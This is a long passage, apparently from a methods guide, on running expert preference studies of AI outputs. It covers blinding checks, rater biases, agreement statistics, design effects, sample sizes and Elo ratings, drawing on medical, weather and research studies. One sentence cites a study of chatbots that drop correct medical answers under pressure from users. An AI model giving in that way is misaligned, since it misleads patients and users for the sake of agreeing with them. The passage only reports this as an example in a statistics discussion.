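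Finally, researchers should ask the experts to guess the sources after all the ratings are in. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* provides a good example. After three orthodontists had scored 312 answers, each saw 30 of them again and guessed which of three AI models had written each one. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the blinding had held, and it probably mostly had. But all three orthodontists did better than chance, and with 30 guesses each, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so a test this small can only detect a serious failure.

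Asking experts to guess whether a text is by a human or an AI before they rate its quality can spoil the ratings. Hack and colleagues asked reviewers this about each abstract just before asking how good it was, which encouraged them to look for signs of AI writing. Rouhizadeh and colleagues sent out the quality ratings and the guessing test together and let people do them in either order.

Asking experts what gave the source away is also useful, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they identified it correctly. The urology reviewers mostly cited generic wording and missing clinical detail. When they rated their confidence at four out of five, they were right 49.8% of the time.

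### How often blinding fails

DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026), in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, asked ten AI tools and four trainee surgeons to write a short review of keyhole and robotic liver surgery. Three experienced liver surgeons correctly identified the AI texts in 73% of 30 judgements and the human texts in 92% of 12. These are small samples, and the tools date from about 2023. Fewer than half of the tools' references were in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, while all of the trainees' references were. All three surgeons thought a human had written the text by GPT-4, one of the strongest models in the test.

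Text from more recent models is harder to spot. Hack and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract for 15 published urology studies. Eight reviewers made 480 judgements on the 60 abstracts, including the originals. Leaving out the few "unsure" answers, they correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones.

Neither figure alone shows whether reviewers could tell the abstracts apart, since a reviewer who called everything human would identify 100% of the human abstracts. Comparing how often reviewers said "AI" about each kind of text is more informative. They said it about 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones, a gap of about 12 points. The gap was only 2 points for Claude and 19 for GPT-5.5, perhaps because GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source. For the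 liver surgeons, the gap was 65 points.

Rouhizadeh and colleagues tested whether nine raters could tell English and French medical reports written by Phi-4, a fairly small open model, from human ones. The raters were right 60% of the time, while a program trained on such reports was right 98% of the time, so the raters missed many clues, mainly in the choice of words. Blinding works as long as experts miss these clues, but people who read AI text every day may learn to notice more of them. The human reports were also unusually polished because many came from published case reports. Hurried hospital notes would have been easier to tell from AI writing.

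Blinding worked much less well when Vollmer and colleagues tested answers to questions about the German guideline on oral cancer. They ran each of five models with and without *retrieval*, which finds relevant passages of the guideline and gives them to the model before it answers. Answers written with retrieval tended to cite the guideline, so the researchers deleted all citations with a program and checked 50 answers by hand. The three experts still guessed whether an answer was written with retrieval, and 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses were correct. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the experts recognised the answers written with retrieval because they were more complete and better grounded. If so, reformatting could not have hidden the source, since the experts were supposed to judge those same qualities.

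The table also includes the doctors studied by Krichevsky and colleagues and the mental health clinicians studied in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Texts | Correct guesses | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Drug advice | 98.6% to 100% of AI answers | 50% |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Guideline answers, with or without retrieval | 98.5% | 50% |
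| DeTemple and colleagues | Surgical reviews | 73% of AI texts, 92% of human texts | 50% |
| Rouhizadeh and colleagues | Medical reports | 60% | 50% |
| Hack and colleagues | Urology abstracts | 49% of AI texts, 62% of human texts | 50% |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Psychological advice | 45% | 50% |

Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled the answers, but ChatGPT's answers were typically 186 words long and the physicians' were 77. They used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study came out.

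### What changes when experts know the source

People usually judge a text more harshly if they think an AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews experiments on this, mostly with people who were not experts in the subject. In one experiment, readers rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI".

A chemistry study found a small effect in the opposite direction. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) trained a model to modify molecules and plan how to make them. Five experienced medicinal chemists rated the model's work and human experts' work out of five, first knowing the source and then, in a separate comparison, without knowing it.

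| Quality | AI, source known | Human, source known | AI, blind | Human, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Feasibility of the synthesis | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When the chemists knew the source, they rated the AI higher on creativity and reasoning. In the blind comparison, they rated it higher on no criterion and preferred the human work 57% of the time. Malikussaid and Nuha write that blinding narrowed the gap between AI and human, but their figures show that it widened on accuracy, feasibility and usefulness. Perhaps the chemists had held the AI to a lower standard when they knew the source. But the changes are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, within the stated uncertainty of most of the scores.

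*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) found no difference between blind and open ratings. Five physicians gave AI answers to difficult clinical questions a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. But the physicians asked different questions in the two stages, and they questioned the models directly only in the open stage. The study was also too small to detect changes like those in the chemistry study. By the paper's own calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a point, or a quarter of a point if scores varied little.

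Experts who know the source may judge the AI's work more favorably, less favorably or no differently, and researchers can't correct for the effect without first measuring it. The safest course is still to blind them.

Experts who aren't told the source of a reply may still guess it. Franke Föyen and colleagues gave 43 clinicians, nearly all psychologists, pairs of replies to letters from a newspaper advice column, one by the newspaper's expert and one by GPT-4. The clinicians could not tell which was which, and on the whole they preferred the AI's advice. But about 94% preferred the reply they believed was the expert's. They rated emotional empathy at an average of 4.1 out of 5 for replies they believed were an expert's, and 2.4 for replies they believed were an AI's.

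The clinicians may have marked down replies they took for AI writing, or they may have assumed that the better reply was the human one. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomize the clinicians' beliefs about who wrote each reply. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly label the same texts "human" or "AI".

A simple calculation shows when suspicion matters. Suppose experts take d points off any text they believe is by an AI. If they say "AI" about a share a of the AI texts and a share h of the human ones, the comparison is biased against the AI by

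d × (a − h).

If d is half a point, the bias is 0.06 points with the urology reviewers' guesses, 0.33 with the liver surgeons', and nearly 0.5 with those of the German doctors, who were almost never wrong. If experts guess at random, they suspect both sources equally often, which only adds noise.

The German doctors' verdict may still have been right. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with antibiotics, as a sedative, which is an error no matter who notices it. But the study can't show how much of the near-unanimous preference was due to such errors.

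When a guessing test shows that blinding has failed, researchers can't repair the ratings they already have. Vollmer and colleagues stopped relying on their expert ratings to show the effect of retrieval and instead used measures that did not depend on the experts, such as whether the citations in an answer matched the passages the model had retrieved. They kept the ratings only as supporting evidence.

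### Biases that blinding leaves in place

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. Experts may judge the second answer against the first, or get tired and stop reading carefully. There is little direct evidence on how strong this bias is in expert panels, but it is easy to check. If an AI wins 65% of comparisons when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right, the experts prefer it 60% of the time and position adds or subtracts 5 points. If each output is on the left half the time, the bias cancels out in the overall win rate.

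The physicians who judged OpenEvidence tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, but radiologists in Phadke and colleagues' study strongly disliked long texts. That study compared three versions of the *impression*, the short conclusion of a radiology report, for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. One version was written by the original radiologist, one by GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, and one by a custom model from the company Rad AI. Rad AI's staff also designed the study and analysed the results.

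GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, the radiologists' 41 and the custom model's 34. Four radiologists judged the cases they had originally reported, and three other radiologists and three oncologists each judged 80 cases. From the differences that Phadke and colleagues report, one can work out how often each group preferred each version:

| Judges | Original impression | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
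|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The radiologists considered GPT-4.1's impressions about as correct as the others and slightly more complete, but much less concise. Length can raise or lower ratings, so researchers have to check its effect in each panel. Comparing a system's results when its output is longer and when it is shorter, as in the OpenEvidence study, can't separate the effect of length from that of useful detail. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) avoids this problem by taking ten reviews of scientific papers and making a padded version of each, with more words but the same content. Evaluators then scored either the short or the long version. If padding makes no difference, a long review should beat a short one half the time.

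Fluent writing could mislead experts in a similar way, but it didn't seem to in the Korean emergency department study. The radiologists rated the language good or excellent in 88% of the reports by Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, and in 78% of the human reports. Yet they found only 41% of Lingshu's reports clinically acceptable. They had the X-rays in front of them and answered separate questions about language and content, which may have kept Lingshu's clear prose from raising their ratings of its content.

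*House style* is the way of writing that experts are used to at their institution or in their country. Radiologists in Korea write very short reports, with a median of five words in this study. MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words and listed one possibility after another. One of the three assessors consistently gave this style low marks for clarity, and the researchers warn that radiologists elsewhere, who write longer reports, might judge it differently. To check for this bias, researchers can recruit experts from places with different habits and publish each expert's average score for each system.

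Experts can also favor a system because it writes the way they do. Rad AI trained its custom model on two to five years of reports by the same four radiologists who later judged it. The independent radiologists liked the model just as much, which suggests that it had learned more than the four radiologists' personal habits. It may still have learned conventions that most radiologists share but GPT-4.1 did not follow.

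Experts can favour their own work even when blinded, because they recognise their phrasing or because they wrote what they thought was important and still think so. Phadke and colleagues waited at least six months before showing the four radiologists their old cases. The four still preferred their own impressions to the custom model's by 9 percentage points, while the independent radiologists preferred the custom model by 1 point. The original four also rated their own impressions as more complete than the custom model's, a difference that was statistically significant for them but not for the independent group.

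Attachment would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 7 points for the 10-point difference between the groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The pattern is also absent from some studies. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, for example, evaluators who had helped write the relevant medical guideline gave AI-written leaflets about the same scores as those who had not.

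Profession made a larger difference. The radiologists almost never chose GPT-4.1's impressions, while the oncologists showed no clear preference among the three. The oncologists found GPT-4.1's slightly clearer than the others but no more useful. An oncologist may welcome an explanation that a radiologist considers obvious. Researchers who recruited only radiologists would have concluded that the general model was unsuitable, even though the oncologists, who receive the reports, did not mind it. Researchers should therefore recruit from every profession that will use the output and report each profession's results separately, since an average would mostly reflect how many of each took part.

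### Bias and legitimate disagreement

The oncologists and the radiologists could both be right, because they need different things from a report. An expert is biased when something irrelevant to the question changes their answer, such as which side of the screen each report appears on. Two radiologists who consistently want different amounts of detail aren't showing this kind of bias, because they disagree about what makes a good report. In Phadke and colleagues' study, half of the comments that explained preferences were about the level of detail.

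The same feature can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. For example, experts can fairly rate a report as less useful on a busy ward because it is long, but length is a poor reason to rate it as less correct.

Agreement statistics can't tell bias from legitimate disagreement, but they do show how much disagreement there is. Suppose two experts each compare an AI report with a human one in 200 cases, and each prefers the AI report 70% of the time:

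| | Second expert prefers AI | Second expert prefers human |
|---|---|---|
| First expert prefers AI | 115 | 25 |
| First expert prefers human | 25 | 35 |

They agree in 115 + 35 = 150 cases, or 75%. But two people who each chose the AI report at random 70% of the time would both choose it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both reject it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would therefore agree 58% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is

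(0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.40.

The experts' agreement is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect. For larger panels, researchers use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which work similarly.

Kappa also depends on how one-sided the choices are. With the same 75% agreement, it would be 0.50 if each expert chose the AI half the time and 0.22 if each chose it 80% of the time. A low kappa can therefore occur because nearly all the answers were the same. The independent radiologists had an alpha of only 0.03 for correctness, probably because they gave almost every impression close to full marks. Their alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, on which the impressions clearly differed.

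Their alpha for which impression they preferred was also 0.03, but they chose GPT-4.1's version only 13.8% of the time, when random choices would have given 33%. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that preferences are just noise, because alpha measures whether experts pick the same output in the same case. If every radiologist disliked GPT-4.1's style but otherwise chose at random, alpha would be about zero despite the shared dislike.

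Low agreement does mean that one expert's choice is weak evidence of what a colleague would choose in that case. It also makes a result from a few experts less certain, because another panel might have different tastes. When the question is about taste, the spread of opinion is itself a result worth publishing, as with the split votes on Flamingo-CXR's reports.

When experts disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, so researchers should have such cases checked again. The German doctors, for example, had an alpha of only 0.49 on whether an answer contained an error. In the pancreatitis study, a third specialist settled each score on which the first two differed. The researchers calculated agreement from the original scores, since the settled scores had no disagreement left to measure.

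Experts who agree closely may still all share the same bias. The German doctors' alpha for preference was 0.94, but all three could tell which answers came from ChatGPT. Vollmer and colleagues' experts also agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.965 (1 is complete agreement). Yet the score they gave one retrieval system rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, and the researchers think the experts' expectations may have raised it.

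## How many experts and cases are enough

The Brisbane study's figure of 43% for AI-written X-ray reports came from 360 judgements by only three radiologists. If 360 different radiologists had each judged a different case, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But three other radiologists might easily have given a figure that differed by more than 5 points.

An expert preference study samples both experts, to represent other practitioners, and cases, to represent other storms, X-rays or problems. A large number of experts can't make up for a small number of cases, or vice versa.

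### What each sample supports

All 56 Met Office meteorologists ranked forecasts for the same three storms. DGMR's share of first places was 93% for the Scottish showers (95% interval about 83% to 98%) and 73% for each of the other two storms (about 60% to 84%). More meteorologists would have narrowed these intervals, but no number of them could have shown from the Scottish showers alone that DGMR was 20 points less popular for the other storms. Similarly, having one forecaster rank many storms would measure that person's preferences precisely but would not show whether other forecasters share them.

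The number of experts and cases a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. If a hospital has six radiologists and all six take part, it can treat them as the whole population and consider only whether the sample of X-rays is adequate. A company that wants to say "radiologists prefer our reports" also needs a reasonable sample of radiologists.

The same choice arises with cases. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten problems. Its success rate on similar problems is a separate quantity and less certain. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. *New Report*, the announcement of that work by NIST, the American standards agency, notes that two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized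 accuracy. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the luck of which questions were on the test.

Anyone who repeats a study should therefore use new experts and new cases. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a psychology paper, argues that a replication needs new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original had. Having a second panel rank the Met Office's original storms would show whether other forecasters agree, but not whether the result holds for other storms.

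### Repeated judgements and the design effect

The usual margin of error for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of independent judgements. DGMR's 89% for medium rain comes from 560 judgements, ten from each of the 56 meteorologists. With p = 0.89 and n = 560, the margin is 2.6 points. The interval that Ravuri and colleagues report is about what one would expect from 560 independent judgements.

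The judgements were probably not independent, because a meteorologist who likes DGMR's style on one storm is likely to favour it on the next. The design effect allows for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of judgements per expert and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same expert. If ρ is 0, one judgement doesn't help predict the same expert's next one, and if ρ is 1, each expert always makes the same judgement.

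Suppose ρ is 0.1, which would mean that the meteorologists' individual rates of preferring DGMR had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 560 judgements carry as much information as about 295 independent ones, and the margin grows to 3.6 points. Even if ρ were 1, there would be 56 independent opinions and a margin of about 8 points, which is still smaller than DGMR's lead.

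The design effect could change the conclusion if the result were closer. If DGMR had come first in 55% of 560 judgements against one rival, the simple formula would give an interval of 50.9% to 59.1%, which excludes an even split. A design effect of 1.9 would widen the interval to 49.3% to 60.7%, which includes one.

Cases can be correlated too. Because the Met Office's events came from 141 days, many of them belonged to the same spell of weather. When Ravuri and colleagues tested differences in the automatic scores, they allowed for this by treating alternate weeks as independent units, which left only 26 units.

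*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that abandon correct medical answers under pressure from the user, used 480 items built from only ten medical questions. Its sample-size calculation includes a design effect to account for correlation among the 48 items from each question. If that correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.7, and the 480 items would be worth about 84 independent ones. Two people labelled every item. The study assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their labels, so adding the second person reduces the variance by a quarter, rather than by the half expected if the labels were independent.

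Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring such correlations. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. From these ratings, they simulated many comparisons between a good model and a worse one, creating the worse model's ratings by randomly changing 30% of the good model's. They calculated the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when the simulation kept track of which person gave which ratings. It was 0.019 when the simulation drew people separately for each conversation, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

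The penalty was larger for a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. On four of the eight measures that Pandita and colleagues tried, allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. The raters were ordinary people judging safety and offensiveness, so the numbers may not apply to experts. But the same kind of correlation arises when each expert judges many cases.

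### The same cases for everyone, or different ones

In a *fully crossed* design, every expert judges every case, as in the Brisbane study. In a *split* design, each expert judges different cases. Ravuri and colleagues gave each meteorologist a different set of storms so that the quirks of individual meteorologists and forecasts would average out.

*Multi-reader multi-case analysis*, which statisticians developed for medical imaging, makes it possible to compare the two. It divides the uncertainty in a result into parts that come from the experts, the cases and the combination of the two. The aim, according to Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, is a result that generalises to the populations of readers and cases. The full formula has seven terms when the study compares how well two kinds of image reveal disease, because healthy and diseased patients are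 separate samples. For a preference study, a simpler version will do:

variance of the result = (expert variance / number of experts) + (case variance / number of cases) + (remaining variance / number of judgements).

The remaining variance includes experts' particular reactions to particular cases, as well as plain inconsistency.

The table gives margins of error for comparing two systems that are about equally popular, so that a single choice between them has a variance of 0.25. Of this variance, 0.025 is assumed to come from differences between experts, 0.025 from differences between cases and 0.20 from everything else. These values match the within-expert correlation of 0.1 assumed above.

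| Design | Experts | Cases | Judgements | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 10 | 50 | 500 | 11.4 |
| Fully crossed, twice the cases | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.6 |
| Fully crossed, twice the experts | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 8.7 |
| Split, 50 cases each | 10 | 500 | 500 | 10.6 |
| Split, 10 cases each | 50 | 500 | 500 | 6.0 |
| Ten groups of five, 10 cases per group | 50 | 100 | 500 | 6.6 |

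With ten experts, the margin can't fall below 9.8 points however many cases they judge, because the differences between the experts remain. Spreading the same 500 judgements over 50 people almost halves the margin. On the same assumptions, the Brisbane figure of 43% would have a margin of about 19 points as an estimate for radiologists in general, but a much smaller one as an estimate for the three radiologists in that study.

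Gallas recommends using this kind of formula to plan a study by first estimating the variances, perhaps from a pilot, and then trying different numbers of experts and cases. If the experts in the pilot mostly differ from one another, the money should go toward recruiting more of them. If they agree but their answers vary widely from case to case, adding cases will help more.

A split design usually gives more precision per judgement, but a crossed one reveals more about disagreement. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* describes a crossed study in which twelve physicians and trainees reviewed the same 17 possible links between body measurements or daily habits and health. Eleven reviewers rated the link between irregular sleep and depression scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for validity, and one rated it 1. The dissenter pointed out that the depression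 questionnaire asks about sleep, so the two were bound to be related to some extent. If only one reviewer had judged each link, the researchers would have seen either a high score or a low one, and no sign of disagreement.

Having every expert judge every case also makes sense when cases are scarce, as with First Proof's unpublished theorems, though few referees are qualified to judge problems in every subject.

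The last row of the table is a compromise called a *split-plot* design, in which experts within a group judge the same cases but each group gets a different set. The margin is only slightly wider than in the fully split design, and every case still has five judgements. Obuchowski, in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, found that this design can be statistically efficient and reduces the number of readings per person. Three methods of analysis gave valid results for it, with nearly the same power.

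The best balance also depends on what researchers want to measure. When Pandita and colleagues compared how opinions were distributed within each chatbot conversation, the designs that gave a significant result with the fewest total ratings had 100 people rate each of ten conversations. One rating per comment was often enough when they compared the majority labels on the social media comments. Researchers therefore need many experts on each case to learn how divided the profession is, but if they only want to know which system wins, they can have fewer experts rate each case and cover more cases.

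### Planning for a given difference

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should decide how small a difference they need to detect. The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a difference of that size if it exists, and 80% is a common target. For a choice between two outputs, tested against an even split at the 5% level, the number of judgements required is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²,

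where p is the true share of experts' choices that favour the better system. If p is 60%, the answer is about 194 untied judgements. With the design effect of 1.9, it is about 370. If p is 55%, it is about 780 before the correction and nearly 1,500 after it. Halving the difference makes a study about four times as large.

The correction depends on how many cases each expert judges. The next table gives the size of a split study that can detect a 60% preference, again with ρ = 0.1.

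| Judgements per expert | Design effect | Experts needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 55 | 275 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 37 | 370 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 29 | 580 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 23 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 22 | 2,200 |

The first few extra judgements per expert greatly reduce the number of experts needed. Going from 50 to 100 cases per expert reduces that number by only one and requires more than a thousand extra judgements. Nineteen experts would not be enough however many cases each one judged. Ten to twenty cases each seems sensible for most studies with expensive experts, but the right number depends on ρ. If ρ were zero, two experts could provide all the judgements.

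These totals leave out ties, because a tie doesn't favour either system. If experts call one comparison in five a tie, getting 194 untied judgements takes about 243 comparisons. In the OpenEvidence study, about 40% of the accuracy comparisons with GPT-5.5 were ties. At that rate, it would take about 325 comparisons.

### When there are only ten cases

The October results from First Proof show how wide the margins of error are in a small study. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. If the problems were a random sample from a larger supply, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be roughly 55% to 99.7% for ProofCouncil and 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of each interval overlaps with the other.

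Comparing overlapping intervals is a crude test here, because both systems attempted the same problems. A paired test is better. It ignores the problems that both systems solved or both missed, since these don't favour either one. Suppose ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as Astra plus two more. The evidence then consists of two problems, and both favour ProofCouncil. If the systems were equally good, each of those problems would be like the toss of a coin, and the probability that both would go the same way is

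2 × (1/2)² = 0.5.

A difference this large would therefore occur half the time by chance. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, one system would have to solve at least six problems that the other missed and miss none that the other solved, which gives p = 0.03. If ProofCouncil really solves an extra fifth of problems and never fails where Astra succeeds, a test of about 30 problems would produce six such differences on average.

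Ten problems provide little evidence about a narrow gap between two systems, but they are enough to detect a wide one. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten and Humanize solved none, so all nine differences favor ProofCouncil, giving a p-value of 0.004.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

When a study compares many systems in pairs, researchers usually convert the results into ratings. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each system a strength and assumes that the ratio of two strengths equals the odds that one system beats the other. If systems A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, B should beat C in 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% of comparisons, A should beat B in 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%, and A should beat C in 6 / (6 + 1) = 86%. The model can make the last prediction even if no expert has compared A with C. In practice, a program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

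*Elo ratings* put the same strengths on a more familiar scale. A system's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that has no meaning. If C's rating is 1000, B's is 1120 and A's is 1311. The probability that one system beats another depends only on the difference d between their ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Ratings don't measure whether any of the systems is good, and ratings from two studies are not comparable unless some systems appear in both.

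*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rank 24 AI systems that propose research ideas. All the systems worked from the same titles and abstracts, and 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between their proposals. That is an average of only about 22 comparisons for each of the 276 possible pairs of systems. The model compensates for this by combining direct and indirect evidence, and each system took part in between 434 and 643 comparisons.

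GPT-5.1 came first for overall quality with a rating of 1294. AI-Researcher, an agent program running on DeepSeek V3.2, was second with 1277. That difference corresponds to GPT-5.1 beating AI-Researcher 52.5% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from an even match. Two Claude models in third and fourth place were half a point apart. But AI-Researcher led DeepSeek V3.2 without the agent program by 177 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

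Chen and colleagues also ran small pilots in biology and physics, each with four experts who made about 50 comparisons each. The intervals for the four systems' ratings were between 227 and 319 points wide. In biology, GPT-5.1 led AI-Researcher by 72 points, which corresponds to a 60% preference. Detecting a preference of that size takes about 194 independent untied judgements between those two systems, but the whole biology pilot had about 200 judgements spread over all four systems. The pilots were therefore large enough to separate the best systems from the worst, but too small to show which of the top two systems biologists prefer.

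The main ranking looks much more stable. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times with half of the experts, the rank correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the overall order of the list, where scores run from 675 to 1294, but neighbours can still swap places without lowering the correlation much.

Length affected the ranking more than the choice of experts did. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal on overall quality 56% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added length to the Bradley–Terry model, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Some of the extra length was probably useful detail, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. But a larger panel with the same preference for long proposals would have reproduced the original ranking with narrower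 intervals, which would not have revealed the effect of length.

### How to count ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. Analysts can leave them out, count each one as half a win for each side, or extend the model to predict them. The choice can change the ratings considerably. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, OpenEvidence won 75% of the untied comparisons, a lead of 194 Elo points. Counting ties as half-wins reduced its score to 65% and its lead to 109 points.

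Leaving out ties is reasonable when testing whether either system has an advantage, but it exaggerates the advantage if readers take the result as the share of all cases in which the better system would help them. Counting each tie as half a win for each system includes the ties, but it gives the same score whether experts saw no difference or had strong preferences that split evenly. A study should therefore publish the number of wins, losses and ties beside any rating.

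In Ideation Arena, experts could also answer "Both Bad", which Chen and colleagues counted as a draw, like an ordinary tie. Draws made up 10.6% of the answers on overall quality and 19.2% on significance, where experts apparently found it harder to choose. This method is a problem because it gives two poor proposals the same half-point as two excellent ones.

The researchers checked whether this mattered by adding an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality to the model and counting each "Both Bad" answer as a loss to it by both systems. The ranking hardly changed, because such answers made up only 0.4% of comparisons involving the top six systems and 4.5% of those involving the bottom six. They would matter more in a field where most outputs are still unusable.

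### How much data a ranking needs

The sample-size formula above applies to two systems. When there are more, researchers can simulate the study before running it. They invent plausible strengths for the systems, generate artificial votes and count how often the analysis recovers the right order. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used this method and found that the probability of recovering the ranking, which it called power, was 87% with 60 participants and 92% with 80. The researchers aimed for about 100 participants and got 106, who made 3,180 valid judgements.

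The order of the systems usually becomes stable before the ratings become precise. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) tested this with listeners who compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages. With seven systems, about 100 listeners were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full results, but the ratings' 95% intervals were still 21 points wide on average. With five systems, it took about 200 listeners, and the intervals were still 17 points wide on average.

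The choice of measure may partly explain why fewer systems required more listeners. If two neighbours swap places, the rank correlation falls to 0.90 in a list of five but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. The same target correlation therefore requires a nearly perfect order for five systems but allows an occasional mistake for seven. Researchers who want to know which system is best should simulate that question directly instead of relying on a correlation for the whole list.

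### Mixed-effects models and unbalanced studies

The calculations so far assume that every expert judges the same number of cases. Real studies often have gaps, because experts drop out or some systems arrive late. A *mixed-effects model* can handle these gaps. It estimates the average preference for a system while letting each expert and each case differ from the average by a random amount.

For a choice between an AI report and a human one, the model might be

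log-odds of choosing the AI = average preference + expert's tendency + case's tendency.

An average preference of 0.4 on this scale means that a typical expert chooses the AI on a typical case 60% of the time. If experts' tendencies have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two thirds of experts would choose it between 43% and 75% of the time on such a case. Researchers can add terms to the model for known influences, such as length or which side of the screen the AI report was on. According to NIST, such models often give more precise estimates for AI benchmarks than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. With only three or four experts, the data contain very little information about how much experts vary, whatever statistical method is used.

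The CoDaS study had the kind of imbalance that calls for such a model. CoDaS is an AI system that looks for health indicators in data from wearable devices and writes up what it finds. Fifteen experts made 76 assessments of manuscripts by CoDaS and three rival systems over 34 sessions. In 21 sessions, an expert scored CoDaS, Biomni and Google's Data Science Agent together, producing 63 assessments. The other 13 assessments were of Google's AI co-scientist, made in separate sessions.

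Judging systems together cancels out differences in reviewers' strictness. If a strict reviewer gives two manuscripts 3 and 1 and a lenient one gives them 4 and 2, both put the first two points ahead. The CoDaS experts differed in this way. Their agreement on scores was only moderate, with an alpha of 0.44, but the panel's average scores ranked the systems very consistently. Strictness doesn't cancel out when a system is judged in a separate session, so AI co-scientist could have scored lower partly because its reviewers were harsher or had no other manuscript to compare it with.

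The researchers accounted for this difference by using a paired test for the systems that experts had scored together and an unpaired test for AI co-scientist, which was scored separately. CoDaS averaged 3.74 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for Data Science Agent, 2.04 for AI co-scientist and 1.63 for Biomni. Experts would have to have been 1.7 points stricter in the AI co-scientist sessions to explain its gap with CoDaS, which seems unlikely. But a slight difference in strictness could reverse the 0.08 gap between AI co-scientist and Data Science Agent, so that gap is not evidence that either system is better.

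Both tests also treat the sessions as independent, although there were more than twice as many sessions as experts. A mixed-effects model with a term for each expert would correct for this. It could also adjust for strictness if enough experts had taken part in both kinds of session.

The number of cases is a more serious limit. The study has a fair sample of experts, but all the manuscripts were about the same three datasets. CoDaS had the highest average on each of the three. If one counts datasets instead of sessions, a paired comparison with any one rival gives three wins out of three and a p-value of 0.25. The experts clearly preferred these CoDaS manuscripts, but the study can't establish how CoDaS would do on a fourth dataset.

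### Showing that a system is no worse

A hospital or weather office may want a new system because it is faster or cheaper, so it often only needs to know that the system isn't much worse than the current one. A study that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small study rarely detects a difference even when one exists. For example, the difference between ProofCouncil and Astra on First Proof's ten problems isn't significant, but that doesn't show that they perform equally well.

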